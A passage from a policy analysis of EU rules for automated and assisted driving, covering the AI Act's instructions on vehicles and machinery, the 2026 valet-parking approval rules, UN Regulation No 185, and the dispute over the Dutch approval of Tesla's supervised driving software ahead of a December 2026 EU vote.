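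The Commission has a firmer duty for machinery than for vehicles. In 2026 the legislators moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, so manufacturers of industrial robots, for example, no longer have to meet the high-risk requirements directly. In exchange, the Commission must adopt delegated acts that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. The acts must ensure that the relevant parts of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act "are reflected", along with its provisions on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028.

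Vehicles were in Section B from the start. Article 109 does not require the Commission to adopt any further acts on automated driving, whereas failing to adopt acts on machinery would be unlawful.

### Road tests and the new dates

Under Article 60a, member states may let manufacturers test high-risk AI for Section B products in real conditions, to check whether it meets Articles 8 to 15. A member state that allows this must adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission before it takes effect. The manufacturer must agree a testing plan with the competent authority, and vehicle law continues to apply.

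The tests check cars against requirements that their manufacturers do not have to meet. The legislators reasoned that vehicle law will eventually contain similar requirements, so the tests could give manufacturers and authorities some early experience. Article 60a also takes safeguards from the AI Act's general rules on such tests, under which participants normally have to give informed consent. A passenger is clearly a participant, but it is less clear whether a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car is one, so Eriksson's concern about members of the public becoming test subjects remains.

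The high-risk rules for products under Annex I will apply from 2 August 2028. ERTICO gives "vehicle safety components" as an example of AI that must comply from that date. This appears to conflict with Article 2(2), under which Articles 8 to 15 will not apply directly to such components, even though Article 6(1) will classify them as high-risk. A supplier of braking software that followed ERTICO's timetable could spend two years preparing for a procedure it does not have to undergo.

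The more important date for vehicles is 27 July 2026, when Articles 102 to 110, including both instructions to the Commission, began to apply. The Commission had already amended Regulation 2022/1426 by March 2026, before it had to take the high-risk requirements into account.

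## 2024 to 2026: approval beyond small series

The Commission aimed to open unlimited-series approval to driverless vehicles by July 2024. It acted twenty months late, in March 2026, and only for automated valet parking. Robotaxis, shuttles and driverless lorries remain under the small-series limit of 1,500 a year. Tesla's supervised driving software has reached European roads through a separate exemption for new technology.

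### Valet parking comes first

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, in force since 24 March 2026, adds an annex on valet parking to the 2022 regulation. Small-series driverless vehicles are exempt from some ordinary approval rules, but vehicles in unlimited series must meet them all. By 2026 the UN regulations on steering and braking included requirements for dual-mode vehicles, so a car driven by a person on the road but able to park itself could comply with them. Manufacturers also had systems ready for mass production.

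The car may not exceed 30 km/h while it parks itself, and the manufacturer must set a lower maximum if the car park requires one. Under the 2022 regulation, a shuttle does not have to avoid a car that cuts in too close for the shuttle to stop. For valet parking, the Commission removed that exception, so the system must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut into, cross or stand in the car's path.

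This duty in effect limits speed, because no car can stop instantly. With the braking and delays that the 2022 regulation assumes for belted passengers, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 30 km/h. If a child could step out from behind a pillar 3 metres ahead, the car would have to pass the pillar at no more than about 17 km/h.

The manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" used in several collision tests, meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A manufacturer whose sensors missed a crawling infant could in principle name something larger. The duty to avoid all collisions would still cover the infant, and the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can require extra scenarios. The safeguard therefore depends on the authority questioning the manufacturer's choice.

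In one test, an object lies behind a curve, near the top or bottom of a ramp, or in the middle of a parking space. The car must stop for it and continue once the path is clear. In another, testers place objects in the car's path that may be hard to detect with its sensors, such as reflective objects or ones that barely stand out from the background. They also cut the wireless link between the car and the car park to check that the system responds safely.

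The car may rely on sensors in the building, which another company may operate, but the manufacturer remains solely responsible for meeting the annex's requirements. It cannot use a fault in the garage's cameras as a defence before the approval authority, though the rule does not determine who pays compensation after a crash.

These requirements alone did not allow approval in unlimited numbers, because the table of laws for whole-vehicle approval had no entry for valet parking. The European Commission added one through Delegated Regulation 2026/1188, adopted on 23 March and in effect since 22 June. Manufacturers can now obtain approval for self-parking cars, vans, buses and lorries without a yearly limit. The same act added an entry for driver assistance systems under UN Regulation No 171, the regulation at issue in the Tesla case.

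### The two acts and the AI Act

The Commission adopted the first act under Article 11(2) of the General Safety Regulation and the second under Article 5(3) of the 2018 framework regulation. The AI Act now requires it to take the high-risk requirements into account when using either power, but that obligation did not yet apply when it wrote these acts.

The Commission could have anticipated the duty, because the AI Act had been law since August 2024. The recitals of the two acts do not mention it, and the valet parking annex shows little sign of its influence. Someone outside the car must be able to stop the system, and the operating manual must name the people responsible for safe operation. Both rules resemble the AI Act's requirements on human oversight, but a safety engineer would probably have asked for them anyway.

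Like the rest of the 2022 regulation, the annex sets no standard for training data, even though car parks are dim and cluttered and people in them push prams, trolleys and wheelchairs. The Commission will have to consider this gap if it uses the same powers to lift the limit for robotaxis or lorries. In November 2026, committees of the European Parliament backed a package to simplify vehicle law, but the package is still pending and has changed neither power.

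### UN Regulation No 185

The UN's vehicle forum in Geneva adopted UN Regulation No 185, on automated driving systems, at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules. The regulation covers cars, vans, buses, lorries and quadricycles (small four-wheeled vehicles lighter than cars).

In March, a co-chair of the group that drafted it explained that it relies less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in service, and a safety case (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A safety case is a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the system is safe. The EU's 2022 regulation has counterparts to all three but also requires physical tests and sets exact collision limits. Without such limits, an approval depends more on how well the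 authority can judge the manufacturer's argument. The forum is preparing guidance on how to interpret the rules.

Expert groups also proposed 93 amendments to adapt older UN regulations to automated driving. Similar changes to the steering and braking rules made unlimited approval possible for valet parking, so these amendments could eventually do the same for robotaxis.

Under the 1958 agreement, countries have six months to object to a new regulation, so No 185 cannot take effect before late December 2026. The AI Act's instruction would apply if the Commission then brought No 185 into EU law by rewriting the 2022 regulation to match, but not if it only added No 185 to the list of UN regulations in the General Safety Regulation.

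### Tesla's exemption

On 10 April 2026 the RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to take over at once. The RDW stressed in its announcement that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. The system therefore falls outside Regulation 2022/1426, which covers only vehicles that need no supervision.

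UN Regulation No 171 sets the rules for systems that assist a driver with steering and speed. In Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, a public summary of its case, the company lists five exemptions from that regulation that it requested:

- to start manoeuvres itself on motorways without asking the driver to hold the wheel, provided a camera can monitor the driver;
- to do the same on other roads;
- to start a manoeuvre even if it has just warned the driver to pay attention;
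- to take bends with more sideways acceleration than the rules allow;
- to exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic.

The legal basis is Article 39 of the 2018 framework regulation, which covers technology that conflicts with existing requirements. The manufacturer must show at least an equivalent level of safety and environmental protection, as Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains. Until the Commission authorises the exemption, the approval is provisional and valid only in the Netherlands, but other member states may recognise it. Ford obtained approval for hands-free motorway driving under the same article.

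The first reason Tesla gives for the conflict is the software's design. The software uses a neural network that learned to drive by imitating people, and Tesla considers the continuous, probabilistic way it chooses a path incompatible with "rules-based, deterministic regulations". The training data largely determine how a car with such a system behaves. Traficom warned that a deep-learning system may struggle in situations it was not trained for.

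The AI Act's instruction to consider the high-risk requirements does not cover authorisations under Article 39, so the Commission can decide on the exemption without considering them. It may still ask about the training data when it judges whether the system is equally safe.

### The dispute over the evidence

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation in Brussels, has led the objections. In a 2026 letter to the Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, it argued that research had found no convincing evidence that assisted driving improves safety beyond what compulsory systems such as emergency braking already achieve. Those compulsory systems are a sensible baseline for new cars in the EU.

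Tesla's main figures use a similar baseline. In North America, cars using its system had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than Teslas that people drove manually with active safety features. They had 48% to 59% fewer minor collisions. Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, so drivers may have used the system mainly when driving was easier. The figures also measure the software and its human supervisor together.

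The European data are much more limited. Tesla's own engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles (about 1.3 million kilometres) in eight countries without a collision that the company attributed to the system. By the usual statistical rule, zero collisions over that distance is compatible with a true rate of up to about one every 425,000 kilometres. Ordinary drivers usually go much further than that between serious crashes, so the result cannot show that the system has fewer of them. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities and reported no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. At roundabouts, the system passed 98.9% of 6,974 tests, which leaves between 70 and 80 that it did not pass.

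The RDW replied to its critics in June. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs by the RDW and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. The RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe, and compared the test vehicles with recent Teslas that met European rules but lacked the system. That comparison could answer ETSC's objection, but the explanation gives no figures from it. The RDW said commercial confidentiality limits what it can disclose.

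The RDW's conclusion about the system also became more cautious, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in June.

By then, nearly 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands had driven about 24 million kilometres without "any relevant incidents". At an average of 50 km/h, that is about 480,000 hours. The Commission's indicative target for driverless vehicles is one death in ten million hours, or about 0.05 deaths in that time. The Dutch record is therefore reassuring about frequent, obvious failures but provides almost no evidence about fatal ones.

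ETSC also cited two US investigations, one into traffic violations such as running red lights and one into failures to detect or warn about degraded cameras. The RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable. This equally weakens the US investigations as evidence against the approval and Tesla's American collision statistics as evidence for it.

What Tesla told the regulator is also disputed. Reuters questioned the company's safety claims in a May investigation based partly on interviews with nine data labellers and a former engineer, according to ETSC's *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking*. The RDW denied that Tesla had supplied misleading data, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026).

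### Whether drivers stay attentive

The approval depends on the driver noticing mistakes and correcting them in time. ETSC asked how the RDW had assessed overreliance after weeks or months of use. It also pointed to a US finding in March that overreliance on assisted driving had contributed to two fatal crashes. The RDW relies on continuous, strict monitoring of the driver.

According to Tesla's evidence, only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America occurred within seven seconds after a driver warning. That is still almost 13 million lane changes. The figure comes from the monitoring system itself, so it excludes any lapse the system failed to detect.

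Traficom pointed out that a driver who has let go must first find the wheel, which may be turning, while still watching the traffic. The agency also examined overtaking on winding two-way roads, where the cameras may not see far enough. *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Traficom nevertheless viewed the system positively overall, and that Finland recognised the Dutch approval in November.

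ETSC (2026) warned national ministers in June that Europe has no independent body like those in the United States to investigate problems with such systems in service. For now, the RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. This should reveal problems sooner, but the RDW is still supervising a system that it approved itself.

### Speed limits and the vote on 15 December

The critics had the most effect on speed. Drivers could originally let the car go up to 50% above the detected limit, or 120 km/h on an 80 km/h road. Tesla argued that drivers needed this margin in case the car misread a sign, and that a car keeping to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. The Swedish transport authority objected in June, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset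 function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the Commission and member states to reject two speed-related functions.

In November the RDW approved cutting the margin to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The setting now returns to zero each time the car starts, and the driver must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026). Tesla also tightened its driver monitoring and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving. These changes make deliberate speeding harder, but they do not remove the margin itself, to which ETSC had primarily objected.

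The TCMV did not vote at two earlier meetings, and the Commission has moved the committee's December meeting from the 1st to the 15th (The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). The German transport minister had already backed approval of Tesla's system in October (Stan, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*, 2026). France, once among the most vocal critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). It has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads.

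The result is still open. Jakobi counts twelve states that have recognised the Dutch approval. If they all voted yes with the Netherlands, Germany and France, the draft would have the fifteen states it needs. But it could miss the population threshold, because Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands together have only about half of the EU's population and most of the other supporters are small. Jakobi reports that the Commission, which is drafting the decision, expects further technical changes before any EU-wide approval.

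If the Commission refuses authorisation, the national approvals lapse after six months. A vote without a qualified majority for or against would probably not end them by itself, since under Article 39 the lapse follows a formal refusal.

If the member states approve Tesla's system, Article 40 of the 2018 regulation will require the Commission to start adapting the ordinary rules to the new technology immediately, in this case by proposing changes to UN Regulation No 171. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same technology. ETSC therefore regards the vote as a major policy decision that a committee would take behind closed doors, and it wants public discussions first. The United Kingdom and Japan have suggested pausing the UN's work on assisted driving, which could delay the changes even after approval.
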